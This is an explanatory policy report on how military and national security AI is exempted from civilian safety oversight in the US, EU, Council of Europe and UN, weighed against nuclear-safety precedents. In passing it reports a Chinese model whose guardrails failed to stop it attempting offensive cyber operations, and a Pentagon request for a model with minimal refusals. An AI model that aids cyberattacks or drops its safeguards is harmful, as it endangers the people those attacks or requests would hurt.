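# Keeping military AI outside civilian AI safety oversight: what is gained and what is lost

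## What civilian AI safety oversight does and what a military exemption removes

Civilian AI safety oversight is the work regulators, safety institutes, standards bodies and developers do to find out whether AI systems are dangerous and to limit the harm when they are. Military and national security uses mostly sit outside it, either because legislators wrote an exception into the law or because officials never extended the civilian arrangements to defence. Both are usually called carve-outs. In *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, Cheverton (2025) surveyed AI rules in the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and Singapore for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. She found that the broadest frameworks expressly exclude military uses, and that the defence community has largely stayed out of the civilian debate and relied on its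 own standards and processes.

The effect of a military exemption depends on what civilian oversight would otherwise have done. In the United States, civilian oversight does less than one might expect from the word "oversight".

### The four functions

Civilian oversight has four parts: testing models before and after release, setting technical standards, collecting incident reports, and assigning responsibility for harm. Much of this resembles car safety regulation, though AI has no system as settled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) makes the comparison, noting that the US road safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards.

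Developers do most of the testing, on their own products. Several governments have added safety institutes that run their own evaluations. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice, the second time after a September 2026 order that, according to the Commerce Department, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the name CAISI is still used, including on its own web page. Its budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

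In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI tests models before and after public release, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The centre's mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, confines it to voluntary agreements and to leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

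CAISI also tests Chinese models, sometimes with the British institute. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cites a preliminary joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The two institutes found that the model's guardrails did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Standards let one laboratory repeat another's test. Standards bodies write them, usually with industry, and in the United States they are mostly voluntary for AI. A current example is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which invited public comment on a draft in November. "Uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives to a person attempting something, such as a novice trying to grow a pathogen. Without an agreed way to measure uplift, two institutes can test the same model and get results that can't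 be compared.

Incident reporting starts once a system is in use. A developer or user who sees it fail dangerously tells a regulator or a shared database, so that others running the same model can look for the same fault. Reporting is mandatory in some jurisdictions and voluntary in others. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, ordered a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The Treasury was to lead it, with the National Security Agency (NSA) among the partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This channel is narrower because it is for cybersecurity, and it would presumably not cover a model that misreads a chest scan.

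The last function belongs mainly to courts and regulators, who decide whether the developer, the deploying organisation or the user is responsible when a system hurts someone. Cheverton found that almost every policy initiative she compared places some responsibility on developers, though the loosest do so only through voluntary commitments, and that enforcement remains difficult. Military operations come under the law of armed conflict instead of domestic legislation. Outside operations the distinction is less clear, and she expects that judges' interpretations of civil law could still create liability for defence bodies.

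### What military AI now is

When most people think of military AI, they think of purpose-built weapons software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with publicly documented uncrewed or AI capabilities, 14 of them already deployed. One is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to help find it. Others are command software, which sorts intelligence and suggests targets to officers. Armed forces and their contractors made these systems for war, though many rely on models and tools from civilian research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards for designing, validating or deploying them.

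The newer part is the commercial frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military prototypes. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that those prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on classified networks, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

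The military already uses AI on a large scale. In May 2026 the department, which the administration also calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, two of its security grades for cloud systems. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is the grade above. More than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work, in its first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

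So one base model, the general-purpose model from which a company makes its different versions, can serve a hospital and a targeting cell. The nearest documented case is Maven, a military command system that runs on software from the company Palantir and that Simmons-Edler and colleagues include among systems for command and targeting. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both. The public can buy ChatGPT and Grok too. (The Pentagon was dropping Anthropic because the company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.)

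The military version is still a different product from the public one, and outsiders have trouble telling how different. Some changes are mundane, such as ChatGPT Mil's support on GenAI.mil for planning, policy and logistics paperwork. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that officials would add more features over time. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a contract document in which the department sought a deeper change, a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was a draft, that it had rejected the clause and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. Whatever the signed contract says, the department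 at some point wanted a model that would respond differently from the public one to dangerous requests, and safety testers care a good deal about how models respond to them.

Civilian tests of a base model provide some information about the military version. CAISI often tests with the safeguards off, which approximates a military model that seldom refuses, so its findings about raw capability should mostly carry over. But CAISI looks for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It has no reason to check whether a model that summarises drone reports mistakes a civilian van for an ammunition truck. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the examples of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and of commanders who defer to faulty planning advice. Testers have to examine the particular use to find faults like these. A military exemption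 therefore matters least for the base model, which civilians may have tested anyway, more for whatever the military does to it afterwards, and most for a weapon that no civilian body has ever examined.

Civilian rules also affect defence because military and civilian systems share a base model. Cheverton calls the boundaries of exemptions porous because a rule on general-purpose models can change what armed forces can buy, even where the law exempts the armed forces themselves.

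### Legal, institutional and informational separation

When people describe military AI as outside civilian oversight, they may mean any of three kinds of separation. The separation can be legal, meaning that civilian rules do not apply; institutional, meaning that a different body does the checking; or informational, meaning that officials classify the findings so that outsiders cannot read them. Secret weapons programmes tend to have all three, which makes them easy to mistake for one thing.

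Suppose an army buys Ferry, an invented system that adapts a commercial base model to plan routes for supply trucks. Parliament has exempted the army from the civilian AI act, but the army sends Ferry to the civilian safety institute anyway and lets the institute publish what it finds. In this case, Ferry is separated from civilian oversight only in law.

Without the exemption, Ferry would have to meet the same requirements as a haulage firm's software. The separation would be only institutional if the army's own test office did the checking and posted the full report online. It would be only informational if the civilian institute did the checking, using inspectors with security clearances, and the army then classified their report because it shows which roads the trucks use. In this second case, campaigning to bring the army under the act would achieve nothing, because the act would already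 cover Ferry and the public still could not read the report.

Civilian and military testers are only partly separate in the United States, at least for commercial models before release. The civilian centre, CAISI, chairs a testing group called TRAINS. Its members have included the Defense Department, the NSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories since it began in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The group's remit includes conventional military capabilities. CAISI's agreements with developers also provide for testing in classified settings.

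Secrecy has also spread to the civilian side. Executive Order 14409 called for a classified process, under agencies including the NSA and the Defense Department, to decide which commercial models have cyber capabilities serious enough for special handling. Developers of those models may then volunteer them for up to 30 days of government examination before selected partners get access. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter in which the senator asked two White House officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and by November ABC News was reporting that publication had stopped. The November draft on uplift covers how to test, so it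 does not replace the missing results. None of this required a military exemption, and outside researchers can no more use a civilian body's unpublished findings than classified ones.

### Self-regulation, independent oversight and external regulation

A separate body may check a system without having the power to require changes. Under self-regulation, the agency that runs an activity also sets and enforces its safety rules, so the army writes the rules for Ferry and decides whether Ferry meets them. Under independent oversight, a separate body can inspect Ferry, report on it and recommend changes, but the army can ignore the recommendations. Under external regulation, the separate body can hold the army to binding rules and take Ferry out of service.

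American military AI is close to the first of these. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the national security agencies themselves to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

Civilian oversight in the United States is also mostly not external regulation. CAISI can inspect a developer's unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so it is at best a weak form of independent oversight. Executive Order 14409 does not require licensing, and in September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". The government has used compulsion in at least one case. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a decision the administration made without a standing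 AI regulator. An exemption from voluntary testing removes something that a developer could have declined anyway, but an exemption removes much more where civilian rules are binding, as in the European Union.

The NSA's new power to judge models is already in dispute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors while leaving the final decision with the agencies. This would provide independent oversight at fairly low cost, because the centres already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts. However, those contracts might also make them reluctant to push back against the department.

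Nuclear programmes are the usual comparison because the United States ran two of these arrangements side by side for decades. A separate regulator came to license civilian power reactors, while the agency responsible for making nuclear weapons set and enforced the safety rules at its own sites. Much of the physics and many of the hazards were the same, so comparing the two records gives some evidence about the effects of each form of oversight. AI differs from reactors in ways that limit how far this evidence applies.

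## Where the law draws the line between military and civilian AI

The European Union's AI Act binds both private companies and public bodies, but it exempts military AI. The exemption depends on what a system is sold or used for, regardless of who made it or how it works. By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention and a United Nations resolution exclude certain subjects, American federal guidance excludes a class of computer system, and California's frontier AI law does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract.

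### The wording of the EU exemption

Article 2 of the EU AI Act defines its scope, and the third paragraph contains the exemption. That paragraph leaves member states' national security powers unchanged. It exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "with or without ...". It also exempts systems that have not been put on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes, such as an American system that sends target lists to a European army.

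The words "where and in so far" mean that the same product can be partly inside the Act and partly outside it. If the maker of Ferry, the invented route planner for supply trucks, sells it only to armies, the Act does not apply. If a haulage firm also buys it, the maker has to comply, but the army can keep using Ferry for its convoys without taking on any duties under the Act.

The Act distinguishes three events. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying it to an organisation for first use, or starting to use one's own. Use means whatever happens afterwards. The Act calls the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. It places most of the heavy duties on providers.

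"With or without modification" means that when a defence ministry uses an ordinary chatbot for defence, that use falls outside the AI Act even if the chatbot is unchanged. The European Union (2024) drafted a narrower exemption for its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. That law exempts products "developed or modified exclusively" for national security or defence, and products designed specifically to process classified information. An ordinary router therefore stays under the Cyber Resilience Act when a defence ministry buys it, because nobody developed or modified it for defence.

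The exemption in the EU AI Act covers only systems provided "exclusively" for military purposes, so a single civilian purpose is enough to bring the provider under the Act. *Recital 24* makes this slightly less clear. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which cannot override them.) The recital's opening sentence omits "exclusively" and, on its own, would seem to exempt a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes. Later sentences rule this out by requiring the provider of such a system to comply, while leaving the armed forces free to use it.

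The exemption also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. But it covers only AI systems, while two of the research exemptions in the same article also cover models. The Act treats systems, which are working products, separately from the general-purpose models they may run on. A company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market therefore seems to keep its duties for the model, whatever its customers build with it.

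### Four cases

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Bans on a short list of practices have applied since February 2025, and the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, govern their data and pass a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the rules. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the technical standards were late. It did not change the military exemption.

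Suppose a company builds a targeting system for a European army. The Act's exemption covers the company, its subcontractors and the army, so none of them has obligations under the Act for that system, now or in 2028. If the system runs on a commercial general-purpose model, the model's provider still has duties, but these concern the model and not whether the system can tell an ammunition truck from a van. The army remains bound by the law of armed conflict, which Recital 24 describes as the more suitable framework for lethal force.

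The line is less clear when someone tunes a commercial model for an army. The provider of the original model has had to document it since August 2025, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. But once the tuned version is part of a system that only the army uses, that system is exempt, even if the tuning removed safeguards that the provider had documented. Because the exemption mentions only systems, a heavily tuned version is arguably a new model, and whoever tuned it owes the duties of a model provider. This argument looks weak for a model that only a defence ministry receives, because the paragraph that contains the exemption also leaves national security to the member states.

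A face-recognition tool that an army used on the battlefield comes under the Act when police use it, because Recital 24 places law enforcement outside the exemption. If the maker sells the tool to the police, the maker is the provider and must make it comply. If the army passes on its own copy, the recital makes the police force responsible as the new user.

Some of the EU AI Act's rules for police already apply. The Act bans live face recognition in public spaces for ordinary policing, such as spotting a shoplifter, but police can seek authorisation to use it for a defined set of serious crimes, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains. Fines for breaking the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any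 enforcement.

The high-risk duties for biometric systems do not start until 2 December 2027. If a maker lawfully sold one unit before then, a grace period lets it keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) set August 2030 as the final compliance date for systems meant for public authorities. It is unclear whether delivering a unit only to an army would qualify a design for the grace period. If it did, a contractor could sell a battlefield tool to police in 2028 without a conformity assessment.

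Suppose a company licenses the same model to a ministry of defence and a bank. The company has had duties as a model provider since August 2025, and licensing the model to the ministry does not reduce them. The ministry has no duties under the Act for its defence work, but it would struggle to argue that sorting job applications from office cleaners serves a defence purpose. The bank's duties depend on how it uses the model. If it only summarises meetings, the bank has few duties under the Act. If it builds a system that decides which customers can borrow, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that start in December 2027. Under the 2026 amendments, the model company must then agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the bank.

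If the company instead sells both customers a finished system, it must make that system comply. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), expects developers who serve both markets to need at least two versions, one compliant and one not. Recital 24 does not require this, since a company can sell a compliant system to both customers. It would have reason to make two versions only if the ministry wanted something that the Act forbids or makes expensive. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that a separate line for national security would be profitable, which suggests that many suppliers will sell defence customers a product that already meets the civilian rules.

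### National security and public security

The Act covers police work but exempts national security work, so whether it applies to an AI system can depend on which of the two the system is used for. EU law uses the term "public security" for the wider field that includes policing. Terrorism and cyberattacks fall under both public security and national security, and the same officials often work in both fields.

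In 2020, the Court of Justice of the EU defined national security in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about the data that governments make telecoms companies keep. According to the Verfassungsblog article, the court tied national security to the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. It includes preventing acts that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. But EU legislation describes public security in nearly the same terms, as protection from a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The court separated the two by how serious and specific the threat is. A threat to national security is grave and either present or foreseeable, while public security deals with the general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances and serious crime.

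Under this test, an intelligence service looking for a cell that it believes will bomb a station next week is protecting national security. A city police force that scans the same station every day because terrorism is always possible is protecting public security. Both might use the same software. Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer cannot apply a distinction based on timing when it puts a product on the market, because the threats have not arisen yet.

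Lawyers disagree most about private companies. In *La Quadrature du Net* the court held that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves. When a state makes companies act in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies. The AI Act's exemption, by contrast, expressly covers companies. Vogiatzoglou says this arguably contradicts the court's case law, which she ranks above ordinary legislation, and that a future ruling could narrow the exemption.

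A fairly good reply is that the court was interpreting an older privacy directive, and that legislators who are free to pass an AI law are also free to limit what it covers. On this view, the EU treaty guarantees the member states a minimum exemption but doesn't stop the Parliament and the member states from agreeing on a wider one. The reply seems right about the AI Act's scope, but it is much weaker for data protection law, where the court's earlier rulings still apply. EU data protection law can still apply to an exempt system if it uses personal data that internet companies or the police first collected.

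The other dispute is about how far a government can stretch the term "national security". Civil society groups fear that ministries will invoke it for border control, and Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent. The Act does not define the term. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 do, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission wants regulators to read the exemptions narrowly. But the guidelines are not binding. Until someone brings a case to the court, national authorities will decide where the line falls, and they may be reluctant to rule against their own security services.

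### Military systems that enter civilian life

Critics of the exemption worry about products like the police face-recognition tool. Besliu (2026) collected their arguments in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, warned that developers may train military systems on data that would not meet civilian standards, such as classified data or data they collected without consent. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that if regulators first see a system when it reaches the civilian market, they cannot fully examine how its makers gathered the data, trained the model or chose their assumptions.

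Slijper gave the example of face recognition. Israeli military intelligence has used software from Corsight to help identify potential targets, and Corsight advertises that it can recognise people with less than half of the face visible. An error rate that an army accepts in war might be unacceptable in a railway station, and a police force buying the software would need test results from conditions like its own.

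Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replied that if anyone uses a military system "even briefly, for civilian purposes, the AI Act applies". He added that military AI is subject to rules even before that point, because defence buyers impose procurement, certification and operational standards that suppliers cannot in practice avoid.

Gambula is right about the law, and the critics' better point is about evidence. A police force can have a legal duty to show that a system complies and still lack the records to show it. The 2026 amendments help a little by requiring the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow technical access for testing when another organisation turns its system into a high-risk one. But a contractor that had only supplied an army could argue that the Act never applied to it and that it was never a "provider". A provider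 can also escape the duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The check is therefore strongest when the maker sells the system to the police, because the maker has the records and needs the sale, and weakest when the army itself passes the system on.

Regulators also have to notice when a military system moves into civilian use. The EU pays for military AI through the European Defence Fund, including €18 million for FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings where data is scarce. Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to follow such systems after the projects end, and the Commission described the fund as only a research and development instrument. Hensoldt, a German defence company in the project, also makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. It told Besliu that nobody has used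 these computers or sensors for civilian purposes. The concern is based more on what could happen than on a documented failure in Europe.

### The Council of Europe convention and the UN panel

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its AI convention places duties on states. Article 3 of the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) covers national security and defence in separate clauses, and the European Commission (2025) described the adopted treaty the same way.

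Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption rests on the assumption that the activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence unconditionally. Neither clause contains the word "exclusively", which the EU's AI Act uses. Because an activity only has to be "related to" national security, a system with mixed purposes could fall outside the convention more easily than outside the AI Act.

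Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a blanket exemption and notes that, according to the treaty's explanatory report, it applies whatever type of entity does the work. While states were still negotiating, ECNL (2023), a non-profit law centre, had argued against such an exemption because older human rights treaties already let states restrict some rights for national security, but only by clear law and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. An exemption removes the need to justify each restriction. The loss is limited, because states that have joined the older treaties remain bound by them. They avoid only the requirements the convention adds, such as assessing an AI system's risks in advance and documenting it well enough for people to contest its decisions.

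The United Nations text imposes no duties on anyone who builds or uses AI, so its military exclusion only limits the scope of the panel and meeting it set up. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning of the* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who publish a yearly summary of research on AI's risks and benefits, and an annual meeting of governments and others called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The preamble limits both to "the non-military domain". Negotiators added this explicit limit in a June 2025 draft, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

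The panel can review studies of how often general-purpose models make things up, but it should not assess what this means for an officer using one to plan a strike. The resolution does not mention national security, so the panel seems free to review research on surveillance by civilian intelligence agencies. The resolution also has no rule for models with both civilian and military users, so the panel has to decide how much it can publish about them.

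### American federal guidance and state laws

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact when its output is a main basis for decisions with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. A separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, covers those systems.

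Federal law defines a national security system by what a computer system does or holds. The definition covers systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information, and others critical to military missions. It excludes routine administrative and business systems, such as payroll and personnel software, unless another part of the definition covers them. The Defense Department is therefore not exempt as an institution. An unclassified Pentagon tool that screens job applicants would seem to stay under the civilian guidance. The classified networks that now carry commercial models would almost certainly fall outside it, even when officers use them for routine paperwork such as leave requests.

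California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates companies that develop frontier models and requires the large ones to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It has no general military exemption, so selling a model to the Pentagon does not exempt a company. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and the law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. A developer would therefore not have to report a failure on a classified network if its contract forbade disclosure, but it probably would if the contract did not address disclosure.

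New York legislators revised their RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely, so it will probably treat federal work similarly. In both states, how far the law applies depends largely on the terms of contracts that the public usually cannot read. The Pentagon and a developer could narrow a state's safety law by agreeing to a strict enough secrecy clause, and state officials might not find out.

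## Why governments keep defence outside civilian oversight

Governments and their supporters give five main reasons for keeping military AI outside civilian oversight. They say that test results could help an enemy, that a regulator could interfere with a mission, and that civilian testers know little about combat. They also say that civilian institutes are more open and better trusted if they do no weapons work, and that states sign more agreements when the agreements exclude their armed forces. Most of these reasons justify some special treatment for defence, though often something narrower than an exemption.

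### Secrecy

A test report on a military system includes the conditions in which the system fails. Suppose testers find that Ferry, a hypothetical route planner for supply trucks, sends convoys down the wrong road when it loses satellite positioning. An enemy who read the report would know to jam the signal.

Even a list of models can be sensitive. Cheverton warns that a civilian register of AI systems could create a security risk even if it left out military tools, because an intruder could look up the commercial or open-source models those tools are built on. American policy follows similar reasoning. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a classified annex and told defence and intelligence agencies to write common test methods at the appropriate classification level.

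Secrecy is a reason to restrict who reads an inspection report. It also favours having few inspectors, since each person with access is another possible leak, but those inspectors could still be civilians with security clearances.

Secrecy also tends to spread beyond the details that would be dangerous to disclose. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts were urging the Pentagon to tell the public more about its renamed AI office, as the office had done under its old name. The new name does not justify publishing less, although some of the office's work may have become more sensitive.

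### Freedom to act

Defence ministries also worry that someone outside the chain of command could switch off a system during a mission. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or prevent its use.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the main recent test of this argument. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on classified government networks (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use cases", and Anthropic refused because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. According to the US District Court for the Northern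 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also told all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the designation, saying that forcing the government to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war would be "a substantial judicial imposition on military operations" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The California court ruled for Anthropic over the summer and called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". In September the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to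 one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials then asked the full court to rehear the case. They argued that the security label was a pretext, because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification.

The April order is good evidence that judges defer heavily to the military in wartime, but much weaker evidence against civilian oversight. Anthropic was a supplier arguing over contract terms, and no regulator or safety institute had tried to stop anything. A supplier can refuse a customer for its own reasons, whereas a regulator acts under a law that can define when it may intervene. NSPM-11 names only companies and adversaries as parties that must not be able to disable a system.

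The need for freedom to act is an argument against external regulation, but it hardly applies to independent oversight by a body that can only inspect and recommend, because such a body cannot halt a mission. Congress chose this weaker form of oversight for nuclear weapons sites in 1988. The argument is also more persuasive during a battle than a year earlier, when the system is still on a test range.

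Another difficulty with a demand for "all lawful" uses is that somebody has to decide what is lawful. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's language on rights as lip service. The former officials complained that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have a tool for mass domestic surveillance, or how it could use one lawfully. An outside reviewer could ask the same questions without any power over operations.

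### Combat expertise and the law of armed conflict

Few civilian evaluators have seen combat, and good performance in combat can look odd to an outsider. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. One panellist pointed out that slowness can be useful in a nuclear crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. A civilian tester might well score a faster system higher. Participants also said that AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations and command to anticipate how their systems would behave in a crisis.

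But they also found that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules for them. An army that tests alone may know what a convoy under fire needs but miss a fault that any model evaluator would look for. One option the Federation of American Scientists put forward for discussion was a testing regime specifically for nuclear-related AI, with regular exchanges between operators, developers, national laboratories and outside experts. CAISI's testing group, TRAINS, already includes both civilian and military specialists, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST.

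Part of the argument is also legal, that armed forces already have their own law. The EU AI Act justifies its military exemption this way, but it exempts national security because that is each member state's sole responsibility and because the work has its own "operational needs".

The law of armed conflict is the right law for deciding whether an attack was legal, but it is much less useful for judging whether software works. For example, it forbids commanders to target civilians but sets no acceptable error rate for a program that distinguishes vans from ammunition trucks. It also applies only to operations, so recruitment software and peacetime logistics fall under other rules.

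### Keeping civilian institutes out of weapons work

A safety institute depends on voluntary cooperation. Developers give it access to unreleased models, foreign institutes share their methods, and scientists choose to work there. Some might stop if the institute also helped to improve weapons. The institute would also have more findings that it could not publish.

The best evidence for this comes from nuclear safety. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments question one another about their civilian power plants. Russia and Ukraine both took part in the April 2026 review meeting, although Russian forces were occupying one of Ukraine's plants. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), asked delegates to take geopolitical disputes elsewhere. The parties sent one another 5,481 written questions beforehand and answered 5,246 on time, according to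 the *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Two countries at war would probably not take part in such a meeting if it also covered warhead factories.

CAISI is a partial counterexample, because it works with the Defense Department and the NSA and has kept its civilian partners. However, those partners are American companies and a close ally, so we can't tell from their cooperation whether an Indian or Brazilian laboratory would be equally open with a body that works with the NSA.

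### Wider international agreement

Negotiators left military AI out of the Council of Europe's AI convention and the work of the UN's scientific panel, which may have made states more willing to join. Nuclear agreements provide a much longer record of what happens when military uses are excluded in return for wider participation.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety applies to "any land-based civil nuclear power plant". Each party must license its plants and have a regulator that can suspend or revoke the licences. It must keep that regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power, and report regularly to the other parties. The treaty sets no detailed safety standards and requires only "appropriate steps". The State Department's letter in the US Senate's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995) noted that the United States could comply without new legislation. Jankowitsch and Flakus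 record in *International convention on nuclear safety* that 84 countries adopted the text without a vote.

By April 2026 the convention had 98 parties, including seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. The exceptions were Israel, which has signed but not ratified it, and North Korea. The total slightly overstates the treaty's reach, because only 37 of the parties have nuclear power plants that are running, under construction or permanently shut down. Thirteen parties, none of them with a power plant, sent no report for the 2026 meeting, and eleven more, including China, sent theirs late. The meeting produced 164 "challenges" and 57 suggestions for individual countries. These figures show that governments examine one another's plants in some detail, but not how many faults were fixed as a result.

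The treaty covers only "land-based" and "civil" nuclear power plants, so it excludes the reactors in submarines and warships and those that make material for weapons. It also excludes enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civilian ones. The State Department said this was because power plants pose the greatest safety risk, since they hold so much energy and radioactive material. The treaty's scope therefore depends on the size of the hazard as well as on whether a facility is military or civilian.

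It is also unclear how many states signed because of the military exclusion. Jankowitsch and Flakus, who both worked for the IAEA, wrote that the drafters limited the treaty to civil power plants on the understanding that talks on radioactive waste would follow. They mention no state that threatened to stay out because of its military sites. The treaty's vague duties probably helped at least as much, since a government gives up little by promising to take appropriate steps. Still, the nuclear-armed states would almost certainly have refused to let one another review their weapons plants, so the exclusion was probably necessary, even if it was not enough.

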